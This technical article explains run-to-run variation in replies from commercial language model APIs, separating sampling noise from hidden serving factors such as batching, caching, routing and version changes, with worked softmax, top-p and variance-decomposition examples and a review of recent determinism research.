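# Why the same request to a commercial language model gets different replies: sampling noise and hidden serving factors

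## How a hosted model produces a reply, and where variation can enter

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Most people who use the strongest models send requests over the internet to an endpoint, meaning an address and a model name, and a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google computes the reply on its own machines. A customer who sends the same request twice often gets two different replies. Some of the difference is deliberate, because the provider's software picks each piece of the reply at random, using probabilities that the model computes. Sampling noise is the variation that comes only from this random draw, with the probabilities held fixed. A serving factor is anything else on the provider's side that changes the reply to an identical request, such as other customers' traffic, a different machine or a new software version.

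### From the prompt to a machine

The provider's software first splits the prompt into tokens, units of text that are a word or part of a word. According to OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide, an English token is roughly four characters long, and "ChatGPT is great!" becomes six tokens: "Chat", "G", "PT", " is", " great" and "!". The same text always yields the same tokens unless the provider changes the rules for splitting it. But OpenAI's guide to prompt caching shows a hidden system message, a block of OpenAI's own instructions, placed before everything the customer wrote. The customer can't set or read this message. If OpenAI edits it, identical requests sent before and after the edit reach the model as different prompts.

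The request also names a model. Some names refer to a snapshot, a version that the provider says is fixed, and others move to newer versions over time. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each of its model IDs refers to one set of weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), and changed weights get a new ID. For older models, Anthropic also accepts short aliases such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which point to the most recent dated snapshot. Some snapshots, such as claude-sonnet-4-6, have no date in their names. OpenAI's chat-latest moves to newer versions, and the company's *Changelog* lists updates to it on August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. Google's "latest" aliases switch with every release after two weeks' notice by email, while its stable models "usually don't change".

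The customer chooses the model name and can see it, so this source of variation is partly under the customer's control. The control is only partial because a snapshot fixes the model's weights but not the software around them. Anthropic warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can all change, and that such updates occasionally alter the model's observable behaviour slightly.

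Next, a router picks one of the machines that run the model. At OpenAI, the choice depends on how busy the machines are, a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of the prompt's first tokens, and an optional key from the customer. Each machine has its own prefix cache, which stores intermediate results for the opening part of earlier prompts. One of two identical requests may therefore reuse stored results while the other, on a different machine, computes them from scratch. Above about 15 requests a minute, some requests may go to other machines. On models before GPT-5.6, the key helps send related requests to the same cache, but it doesn't guarantee that they reach the same machine. The reply includes the number of prompt tokens that came from the cache. Eligible customers can also choose a processing region for each request, but not the individual machine.

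### From the batch to a set of scores

On the chosen machine, the server computes several requests together in a batch, usually from different customers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers do this because the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic are built for parallel work and would otherwise sit partly idle. The makeup of a batch depends on what other people send at that instant, and the customer can neither set it nor see it. A different batch can affect the result because computers round off as they add, and the batch can change the order of the additions.

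Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that the main computation on an inference server can count as deterministic while the results still vary for its users. This happens because the server can return the same numbers whenever it gets exactly the same batch, but a customer supplies only one request in the batch.

The computation ends with a list of logits, one raw score for each token in the model's vocabulary. These scores apply only to the next token of the reply. No random draw has happened yet, so any variation up to this point comes from serving factors.

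### From scores to a token

A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. With z<sub>i</sub> for the logit of token i and T for the temperature, a number that many endpoints let the customer set, the probability of token i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature favours the top token and a high one evens out the chances. At T=0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as an instruction always to take the token with the highest logit.

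Many endpoints add a second control, nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They found that sampling from the full distribution gave incoherent text, and they blamed its tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together hold too much of the probability. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the rest, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

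Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 1 with top-p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.731 |
| blue | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| green | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 | 0 |

In the last column, "red" alone has a probability below 0.9. "Red" and "blue" together reach 0.910, so the rule drops "green" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.910.

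Temperature changes the gaps between token probabilities but not their order, so "red" stays ahead of "blue" in every column. Serving factors can change the order. Fu and colleagues point out that the fluctuations they measured can reorder tokens, and that if the top two are nearly tied, a tiny shift in the logits is enough to change the reply even at T=0. The same shift affects some probabilities more than others. In a two-token vocabulary, a small shift in the difference between the logits changes the first token's probability p by about p(1−p) times that shift. A shift of 0.04 thus moves a probability of 0.50 to about 0.51, but moves 0.99 only to about 0.9904. In real models, Fu and colleagues likewise found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 hardly varied.

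The software now draws a token. One simple method is to lay the probabilities end to end and pick a random number between 0 and 1. In the T=1 column, a number below 0.665 gives "red", one between 0.665 and 0.910 gives "blue", and anything higher gives "green". Computers generate such numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Some providers let the customer set the seed.

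A seed fixes the random numbers but not the probabilities. Say the random number is 0.662, which gives "red". If a different batch lowers the probability of "red" to 0.660, the same seed and random number give "blue". OpenAI promises only a "best effort" and says that replies will mostly match if the seed, the request parameters and the system fingerprint all agree. The system fingerprint is a code, returned with the reply, that identifies the configuration of the provider's system. The customer can see it but not set it. Microsoft, which also offers OpenAI's models, says it is "not uncommon" for replies to vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.

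Customers are getting fewer controls over sampling. According to its changelog, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperature or top-p values, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same for that Anthropic model. Such endpoints still sample at random, but customers cannot turn the randomness off.

### From one token to a whole reply

The server adds the new token to the text so far and repeats the computation for the next one. It stops when the model produces a special end token or the reply reaches a length limit. Because each step takes all earlier tokens as input, a difference in a single token, whatever its cause, changes the input to every later step, and the two replies may diverge from there.

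Longer replies are therefore less likely to match exactly. If each token had an independent chance of one in a thousand of coming out differently, two replies of 500 tokens would match with probability 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.61. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only illustrative, and real chances vary greatly from token to token, but the effect of length is consistent with Microsoft's observation that requests with a higher length limit are generally less repeatable. Models that reason before they answer take more steps. On Claude Fable 5.1 the reasoning is always on and its amount varies with the request, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, so a customer cannot reduce the number of steps by switching it off. The same guide describes safety classifiers that can decline a request, after which another model may answer if the customer has set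 up a fallback. The customer can see the refusal in the reply's stop reason.

### Three levels at which variation shows

Researchers have measured run-to-run variation in token probabilities, in the exact text, and in task scores. Results for one measure do not carry over to another, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

Token probabilities are the most sensitive of the three. Some APIs return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. For the first token of a reply, these are computed before any token is sampled, so any change in them must come from a serving factor. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks and found that the log probabilities fluctuated around their averages. Later tokens are harder to compare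 because the text before them must be identical, so Fu and colleagues analysed repeated runs only up to the point where one of them diverged. Many endpoints also don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) did.

Comparing the exact text requires only the replies, but probabilities can change a lot without changing any word, and one different comma makes two replies count as distinct. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports repeated requests at T=0, where the random draw should play no part. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and the open model llama3.1-8b in about 9%. The replies from gpt-4o-mini were still similar, averaging 0.89 on a measure of shared wording where 1 is a perfect match. At T=0.7 almost every run gave a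 new text and the measure fell below 0.52. Most of the variation in wording at ordinary temperatures thus appears to be sampling noise, at least for these two models, though a count of distinct texts cannot show whether serving factors also have a smaller effect.

Task scores can stay the same while the text changes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, and for 33 of the requirements the number of valid test cases never changed, although the test cases themselves could differ. Three runs are too few to rule out small shifts. An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers. A model that fails questions 1 to 4 of a hundred one day and questions 5 to 8 the next scores 96 both times. A serving factor can also make a model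 slightly worse at everything, which lowers the average even though no single reply looks unusual given the normal variation.

### The question in terms of variance

*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026), a protocol for repeating the same query to a model, splits the variance of a measured quantity (its average squared distance from the mean) into components for the random draw of tokens, the wording of the prompt, the choice of model, and the model's version and the time of the query, plus a term for interactions among them. For one prompt sent to one named model, wording and model choice are fixed, which leaves the random draw and the version and time as sources of variation.

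However, the split has no separate component for variation caused by changes in the batch. A batch can change from one request to the next, within the same second and on the same version of the model, and in a set of replies the effect would look like sampling noise. The question is therefore how much of the variation between identical requests comes from sampling noise and how much comes from serving factors, both the slow ones that follow the calendar or the clock and the fast ones that change with every batch.

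## What theory says about telling the two sources apart

Temperature and the other decoding settings control how strongly a serving factor changes the choice of each token. The change is easier to detect from the replies when it affects more of them in the same way. If the provider's system changes state with every request, no number of replies is enough to separate serving factors from sampling noise.

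### How temperature scales a small shift

Take two tokens whose logits differ by a gap d. At temperature T, softmax gives the leading token the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

Dividing the previous section's rule by T extends it to any temperature, so a small change in the gap moves p by about p(1−p)/T times that change. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) uses the version for a full vocabulary, in which raising one token's logit raises its own probability p at the rate p(1−p)/T and lowers another token's probability q at the rate pq/T.

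Suppose a serving factor turns a gap of 0.02 into a gap of −0.01:

| Temperature | Probability before | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.612 |
| 0.1 | 0.550 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 0.5050 | 0.4975 | 0.0075 |

At temperature 0 the chosen token changes every time, but at temperature 1 even two runs that use the same random number would pick different tokens in only 0.75% of cases.

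Nair proves that if no logit moves by more than ε, no probability moves by more than ε/(2T). The gap in this example can change by 0.03 if one logit falls by 0.015 and the other rises by 0.015. The bound is then 0.0075 at T=1 and 0.075 at T=0.1, and the change in probability for the near-tie almost reaches it. As T approaches 0, the bound grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for greedy decoding (always taking the top token).

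Lowering the temperature concentrates the effect of serving factors on the few tokens where the model is nearly undecided. Where one token leads clearly, it can shrink the effect. With a gap of 2, the leading token has a probability of 0.881 at T=1, and a shift of 0.03 moves it by about 0.003. At T=0.1, the token's probability is within a few billionths of 1, and the same shift moves it by less than a billionth. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proves that as T falls to 0, a small change to the model becomes undetectable if one token leads alone and maximally detectable if two or more tie. Some auditors therefore search for prompts where the top tokens nearly tie.

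*The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that when tokens tie exactly for the highest logit, a very small temperature splits the probability evenly among them, while greedy software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, typically by taking the token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. The choice between tied tokens is therefore random at T=0.0001 but the same every time at T=0, unless a serving factor slightly changes one of the logits.

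Fu and colleagues checked the role of softmax by measuring the logits. The logits varied by similar amounts whatever the token's probability, so probabilities near 0 and 1 are steadier because of the softmax formula, not because the arithmetic is more accurate there.

### Cut-offs and long replies

Nucleus sampling adds sudden jumps in token probabilities. Suppose top-p is 0.9, the two leading tokens have a combined probability of 0.899, and a third token has 0.05. The pair falls just short of 0.9, so the software keeps the third token, which after rescaling has a 5.3% chance (0.05/0.949) of being drawn. If a serving factor raises the pair's probability to 0.901, the pair reaches the threshold alone and the third token can no longer be drawn. Raising both leading logits by about 0.022 relative to all the others is enough to cause this.

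The size of the jump depends on the probability of the token at the boundary. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) explains that the nucleus widens when the model's probabilities are flat and narrows when they are peaked. In a flat distribution, the boundary token is usually one of many low-probability tokens, so losing it hardly matters. In a peaked one, the top token might have a probability of 0.899 and the boundary token 0.10, and a tiny rise in the top token's probability would remove the boundary token from the nucleus.

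Fu and colleagues concluded that top-p doesn't protect against serving factors. They reasoned that it discards unlikely tokens whose probabilities have drifted upwards, but keeps tokens with mid-range probabilities, where the large fluctuations occur.

The order of temperature scaling and nucleus selection also matters. Żatuchin's formulas apply the temperature first. *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning* (2026) notes that the set of candidates then depends on the temperature, whereas selecting the nucleus first gives the same set at every temperature. In the three-token example from the previous section, with T=2 and top-p at 0.9, applying the temperature first keeps "green", with a probability of 0.186, because "red" and "blue" together reach only 0.813. Selecting the nucleus first removes "green". A provider that switched the order would change its customers' replies without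 changing the model or any setting they can see.

Small shifts also matter more in long replies. With the previous section's illustrative chance of divergence, one in a thousand per token, 1,000-token replies match in about 37% of pairs. When the chance varies from token to token, the share of identical pairs is roughly e<sup>−C</sup>, where C is the sum of the chances. A few near-ties can therefore reduce matches as much as a thousand slightly uncertain tokens. Ten tokens with a 10% chance each, and no risk elsewhere, leave about 35% of pairs identical. Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could use the token probabilities from a single run to estimate how prone a reply is to diverge.

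With ordinary sampling and no shared seed, comparing exact texts reveals almost nothing about serving factors. If two independent draws agreed 90% of the time at each token, only about three pairs of replies in 100,000 would still match after 100 tokens, even on a perfectly stable server. The near-tie in the table shows the same problem for one token at T=1. Two draws from the original probabilities differ 49.995% of the time, while one draw from before the shift and one from after differ 50.0025% of the time.

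### Splitting the variance

Let Y be a number that describes one reply, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let S be the hidden serving state, meaning everything on the provider's side that affects the probabilities: the batch, the machine, the cache, the number format and the version. The law of total variance then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

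Sampling noise contributes E[Var(Y|S)], the variance of the replies within a fixed state, averaged over all states. Serving factors contribute Var(E[Y|S]), the variance of the average reply across states. Dividing this second term by the total variance gives the intraclass correlation.

Suppose 10% of calls reach a server on which the model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, and the rest reach one on which it succeeds 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77. A score of 0 or 1 with average p has variance p(1−p), so the components are:

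| Component | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.16 | 0.1690 |
| Serving factors | 0.1 × (0.50 − 0.77)² + 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.77)² | 0.0081 |
| Total | 0.77 × 0.23 | 0.1771 |

Serving factors account for only 4.6% of the variance of single replies, even though one call in ten gets a much worse model. A small variance component therefore does not prove that every customer gets good service.

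The split also depends on what Y measures. If one server's replies always scored 0.5 and another's scored 0 or 1 with equal probability, both would average 0.5 and the serving component would be zero, even though the replies would be plainly different. Serving factors can also affect the sampling component. In the earlier example, moving a call to the weaker server raises its sampling variance from 0.16 to 0.25, and the formula treats that increase as sampling noise.

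Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies the same law to benchmarks, with the question in place of the hidden state. Wang separates "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from different answers to the same question, and finds that prediction noise is typically larger when two models answer the same questions. On a commercial endpoint, prediction noise would include both sampling noise and the effect of any serving factor that varied between answers. The two don't need to be separated to compute an error bar, because averaging many answers shrinks both, provided each answer gets its own serving state.

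### Why a fresh hidden state leaves no trace

Suppose the provider's system enters a new state for each call, with fixed probabilities and without regard to earlier calls. Write π(s) for the probability of state s and P<sub>s</sub>(r) for the probability that the model gives reply r in that state. The customer sees replies r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>n</sub> but none of the states. Because the calls are independent, the probability of the whole set is

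$$P(r_1,\dots,r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \sum_s \pi(s)\,P_s(r_i) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \bar{P}(r_i)$$

where P̄ is the average of the states' distributions, weighted by how often each state occurs. The individual states have disappeared from the right-hand side. A provider with a single unchanging state and the distribution P̄ would produce every possible set of replies with exactly the same probability. No statistical test can tell the two providers apart, however many replies it uses, because there is no difference in the data for it to find. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentifiable.

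In the example, the provider with two servers looks exactly like a provider with one server and 77% accuracy. Both produce independent scores with an average of 0.77 and a variance of 0.1771. Other arrangements would produce the same results, such as 30% of calls at 70% accuracy and the rest at 80%.

The result holds for complete texts as well as scores. It also holds when the prompts vary, because each prompt has its own averaged distribution. Putting twenty questions in one request does not separate the two sources either. If some requests reached a weak server, the quality of the twenty answers would be correlated, but a single model can produce the same correlation because each answer depends on the text of the earlier ones.

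Outside knowledge makes it possible to tell the two sources apart. A customer who knows that one server scores 80% and the other 50% can infer from an overall score of 77% that the weaker one handles 10% of calls. Audits for substituted models use the same principle. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers several attack scenarios, including randomized substitution, in which a provider sends only some calls to another model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes an audit of relays, services that resell access to models. The auditor records a reference fingerprint of each claimed model, then estimates what share of calls went to a different one.

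Such estimates are less accurate when the references are more alike. In tests from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a different base model answered every call, yet the average estimate of the diverted share was 0.53 and the audit flagged 78% of cases. When the same model ran at a slightly different temperature, the estimate was 0.04 and the audit flagged 8%, barely above its false-alarm rate. The audit is meant to detect substitution and ignore such changes, but a temperature change made by the provider is still a serving factor. Customers rarely have a reference for a proprietary model, because they can reach the model only through the endpoint they want to test.

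### When several replies share a state

The proof fails as soon as replies share a state and the customer knows which ones do. Suppose that 20 calls in a session all go to the same server, with the same 10% chance as before that it is the weaker one. Averaging the 20 scores divides the sampling noise by 20 but leaves the difference between servers untouched:

$$\frac{0.1690}{20} + 0.0081 \approx 0.0166$$

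If each call had its own server, the variance of the session average would be 0.1771/20, or about 0.0089. When all 20 calls share a server, the variance nearly doubles, although single replies look the same. The customer then learns about as much about long-run accuracy from the 20 replies as from 11 independent ones. A longer session would help little, because the variance cannot fall below 0.0081.

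Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, point out that researchers often repeat a query and average the results, assuming that every reply is an independent draw from one stable distribution. If the distribution shifts over the day, replies from one hour give a precise estimate for that hour only, and replies from a longer period give an average that depends on when they were collected. In their own study, they sent ten queries every three hours, so the replies in each group shared a time of day.

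Detecting a shared state is easier than describing it. In the two-server example, two replies from the same session are both correct 60.1% of the time, against 0.77², or 59.3%, for independent replies. The difference, 0.0081, is exactly the serving component, so pairs are enough to measure its size, but not to determine each server's accuracy or share of requests. Two equally busy servers with accuracies of 68% and 86% would have the same average and the same serving component, so telling the two cases apart takes at least three replies per session. All three are correct 47.3% of the time in the original case and 47.5% in the alternative.

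Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that, with m hidden states, groups of 2m−1 observations from the same state always determine the states and their frequencies, while groups of 2m−2 sometimes do not. A guarantee therefore requires three replies per group for two servers and five for three servers. Full texts can require smaller groups than right-or-wrong scores do. *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations* (2020) notes that groups of three are enough for any number of states if the states' distributions are linearly independent (none is a weighted combination of the others).

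These theorems assume unlimited data. It would take more than 250,000 triples just to make the difference between 47.3% and 47.5% twice its standard error. Rare states may also not appear in the sample at all. With ten sessions, for example, there is a 35% chance that none reaches the weaker server.

OpenAI routes requests partly by their opening tokens, so identical prompts sent within a minute may all reach the same machine. A customer who compares ten such replies would then measure the sampling noise on that machine and miss the differences between machines.

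### What else breaks the tie

States that persist from call to call can separate sampling noise from hidden serving factors. So can four other kinds of evidence: several completions from one request, returned log probabilities, seeds that the service honours, and records of latency or version.

Some APIs return several completions of the same prompt from one request. If the server computes them together, they share a machine, a model version and much of the same batch, so a customer can compare variation within requests with variation between them. This is the session design with each request treated as a very short session. The comparison is imperfect because a provider may split the completions across machines, and the batch can change while the server is still generating them.

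Log probabilities for the first token remove the random draw from the measurement. In the near-tie example at T=1, the leading token has a probability of 0.5050 in one state and 0.4975 in the other. If the API returns enough digits, one call from each state is enough to show the difference. A customer who counted sampled tokens instead would need about 36,000 replies from each state for the difference to be twice its standard error, and would have to know which state produced each reply. But the customer can't tell from log probabilities what caused a shift or whether it affects the accuracy of complete answers.

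A working seed also removes the random draw. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *DiFR*. They explain that most inference software picks a token by adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so a provider and a checker with the same seed can disagree only because their logits differ. The researchers generated replies from three open models at T=1, then ran each finished reply through a trusted copy of the model. This compares every token given the same preceding text, so an early difference does not affect later comparisons. Over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The top-p cut-off also caused a problem in this test, because the measured disagreement is infinite if the checker's nucleus excludes the provider's token, and the researchers had to cap it.

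They also tried a check that needs no shared seed, based on the average log probability of the sampled tokens. It required roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect problems such as quantization. It was also easy to defeat. The researchers adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched that of the original, and detection fell to nearly chance level. The seeded test still worked, which shows that two serving states can have the same average and still differ token by token.

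Even the seeded test shows only that the logits differ, so the user must decide which differences are acceptable. For one of the three models, a legitimate alternative implementation differed from the reference about as much as a version with a compressed cache did.

This method requires a copy of the model, which customers of closed models don't have. They can instead send the same request twice with the same seed and attribute any difference to a serving factor, but only if the provider uses the seed. They can check this by testing whether replies with the same seed match more often than replies with different seeds. If they don't, the provider is probably ignoring the seed, and the differences may be sampling noise.

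Records such as latency, the time of the call or a version code help by standing in for the hidden state. If a record Z has no connection with the reply except through S, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid Z]) \le \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid S])$$

so the variation that Z explains is a lower limit on the serving component. Suppose that in the two-server example 80% of calls to the weaker server are slow, against 10% of calls to the stronger one. Accuracy is then about 66% for slow calls and 79% for fast ones. Grouping by speed recovers a variance of 0.0025, less than a third of the true 0.0081. A weak link between latency and quality may therefore hide a stronger link between the server and quality.

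Total response time, however, is a poor measure to record because it increases with the length of the reply, and length may be related to accuracy even when the server is stable. The time to the first token avoids this problem for models that do not reason before they answer, because the length of the reply cannot yet affect it.

### The Dice Roll Method's variance model

Żatuchin's protocol for repeated queries rests on a more detailed split:

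$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_{tok} + \sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{V,T} + \sigma^2_{int}$$

The terms in this equation are, in order, the components named earlier: token sampling, prompt wording, model, version and time, and interactions. The equation has no term for serving factors that change with each batch, whereas in the law of total variance every serving factor contributes to the part that comes from S.

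Terms like these add up only under certain conditions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) lists them for a similar split. Repeated replies must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the statistics. The effects must be additive, apart from interactions between pairs. The random effects must be independent and average zero.

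A hosted model can violate each of these assumptions. If the serving state varies with the time of day, replies collected close together resemble each other, so their order matters. A researcher who queries one model in the morning and another at night mixes the effect of the model with that of the hour. The same shift in logits can change the reply when the top tokens are nearly tied but not when one is clearly ahead, so the effect of a serving state depends heavily on the prompt. Żatuchin's interaction term could account for this dependence on the prompt, but only if the study recorded or grouped the serving states.

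The token term also leaves out variation caused by batching, because Żatuchin derives it from the temperature and nucleus formulas, which take the logits as given. At T=0 with a single top token, those formulas allow no variation. Yet Żatuchin's reanalysis of an independent dataset, with ten identical runs per prompt at T=0, found variation between runs for every combination of task and model. In the equation, that variation can only fall under version and time, even if it came from batches that changed between calls. Żatuchin does list batched inference among the causes of variation at T=0, citing earlier research, but gives it no separate term and, in discussing the equation, treats changes in batching as a source of drift between time windows.

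The fitted model is simpler than the equation. In the largest analysis, three models each answered 250 questions five times, and Y was based on the number of brands in the answer. Differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variance. The remaining 16.2% was variation between repeated answers, which Żatuchin describes as token-level sampling plus "unmodelled residuals". Sampling noise therefore accounts for at most 16.2% of the variance, and for less if serving factors also contributed variation from call to call.

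A state that lasted through all five runs of a question would go into the other component and make the measurement look more reliable than it is. Żatuchin measures reliability by

$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{cell}}{\sigma^2_{cell} + \sigma^2_{\epsilon}/n}$$

where σ²<sub>cell</sub> is the variance between combinations of model and question, σ²<sub>ε</sub> the variance between repeated answers, and n the number of runs. With the estimates of 0.414 and 0.080, five runs give G = 0.96. If, hypothetically, 0.05 of the 0.414 came from temporary states that each lasted through one set of five runs, the correlation between that set and a repeat on another day would be only 0.364/0.430, or about 0.85.

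For one prompt and a fixed serving state, whole replies are independent, because each call starts from the prompt with new random numbers. Żatuchin argues that repeated replies are not independent, partly because the tokens within each reply depend on each other, but that dependence does not carry over from one reply to the next. Replies become dependent when they share a state that varies over time, which is what a study of serving factors needs to detect.

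The paper's evidence does not show how often this happens. Its main drift test compared the first and second halves of a run of 150 answers that lasted 36 minutes. A comparison of counts flagged none of the 15 combinations of model and prompt, but Żatuchin calls the test weak. However long the run, the test would miss a state that changed with every call, because both halves would have the same averaged distribution.

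A second check used three datasets from other teams. Variances from the first ten runs predicted the reliability of later averages in 37 of 39 cases, which supports the rule for choosing the number of runs. But the check compared random subsets of runs, which mix early and late replies. If a serving state lasted an hour, the replies it affected would fall on both sides of the comparison and would hardly affect the prediction.

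The paper also warrants some caution. Żatuchin withdrew the reliability figures in its first version after finding that they matched the output of a synthetic data generator. Żatuchin also runs a company that sells a product based on the method. The corrected analysis discloses both facts.

The equation can accommodate fast serving factors with one more term. For one prompt and one named model, let σ²<sub>a</sub> be the variance from states that last through a session, σ²<sub>b</sub> the variance from states that change with every call, and σ²<sub>e</sub> the sampling noise. If the three effects are independent, the average of n replies in a session has the variance

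$$\sigma^2_a + \frac{\sigma^2_b + \sigma^2_e}{n}$$

From the scores of many sessions, a researcher can determine σ²<sub>a</sub> and the sum σ²<sub>b</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>, but can't separate the two terms in that sum, even with more replies or more sessions. Separating them requires log probabilities, a working seed, or a server whose batches the researcher controls.

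## Batch size and rounding: experiments on servers researchers control

Researchers who run an open model on their own server can choose which requests share a batch, repeat that batch exactly and read every logit. Commercial customers can only guess at the state of the server that handles their requests. Since 2025, several teams have used servers they control to work out how other people's traffic changes a reply and by how much.

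### How traffic changes a sum

A computer keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next value above 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 and 1 are added first, they make 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these numbers, but order can still change the total for others.

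A language model computes many sums for every token. Matrix multiplication, which takes most of the time, adds up thousands of products for each entry in its result. Attention, which brings in information from earlier text, sums over all the earlier tokens. Normalisation, which keeps values in a workable range, sums over all the numbers that represent one token. The GPU runs a kernel for each step, which is a small program written for that operation.

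*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how batch size can change the order in which a kernel adds numbers. Suppose a request needs the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d, on a GPU with two processors. If the request is alone, one processor adds a and b while the other adds c and d, and the kernel then computes (a+b)+(c+d). If four requests arrive together, there is enough work for both processors without splitting any sum, so each processor handles whole requests and computes ((a+b)+c)+d. Each method is the faster one for its batch size. The two results are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently.

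The serving software makes many such choices. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several that depend on the batch, including how many pieces attention divides the earlier text into and how several GPUs combine their results. The size and shape of the batch matter here, not what the other customers wrote. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that the numbers from other requests never enter a token's own sums.

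Batch size depends on traffic. Servers add new requests and drop finished ones between tokens, so a batch may change many times during a single reply. When traffic rises, the batch grows and the kernel adds numbers in a different order. This shifts the logits slightly, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

Thinking Machines Lab used a single matrix multiplication to show that batch size can change a numerical result. The team computed the first row of the result on its own and then as one of 2,048 rows. One entry differed by 1,669, and rerunning the script gives the same difference. The difference was so large because the inputs ran from −1,000 to 1,000, and a running total can reach about a billion before positive and negative terms cancel. In a working model, the differences are usually tiny.

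### The older explanation

A common earlier explanation also started from rounding, but traced the randomness to the GPU itself. The GPU's processors finish in an unpredictable order. If each one adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes (an atomic add), the order of addition changes from run to run. On this account, even a request running alone on the server could get different logits each time.

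Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results identical to the last bit, even though the processors worked in parallel and rounded their arithmetic. This happens because atomic adds, which can combine numbers in a different order on each run, are rare in the computation that produces logits. There are usually enough separate sums to give each processor its own. When a kernel splits a sum, it can combine the pieces in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

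Repeating one multiplication tests only one kernel. Zhao and colleagues' system is a broader test because it keeps most of the ordinary kernels and holds the shape of the work constant. It processes each prompt alone, then pads the batch to the same number of requests at every later step. The researchers also had to make GPUs combine their results in a fixed way and stop attention from splitting its sums during generation. In their tests, replies were then identical whatever else the server was doing. If processors finishing in random order had been the main cause, a constant batch shape would not have removed the variation.

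*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some libraries do use atomic adds for speed. The *Batch Invariance* page in the documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, describes replacing atomic adds in one kernel for LoRA adapters, the small sets of extra weights that customise a model. A provider that serves customised models could therefore have both kinds of variation. But most later work follows He's account. For example, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the changed tokens to kernels whose order of summation depends on shape.

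### A thousand replies about Richard Feynman

To see the effect on whole replies, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open model from Alibaba. Each reply was 1,000 tokens long. There were 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

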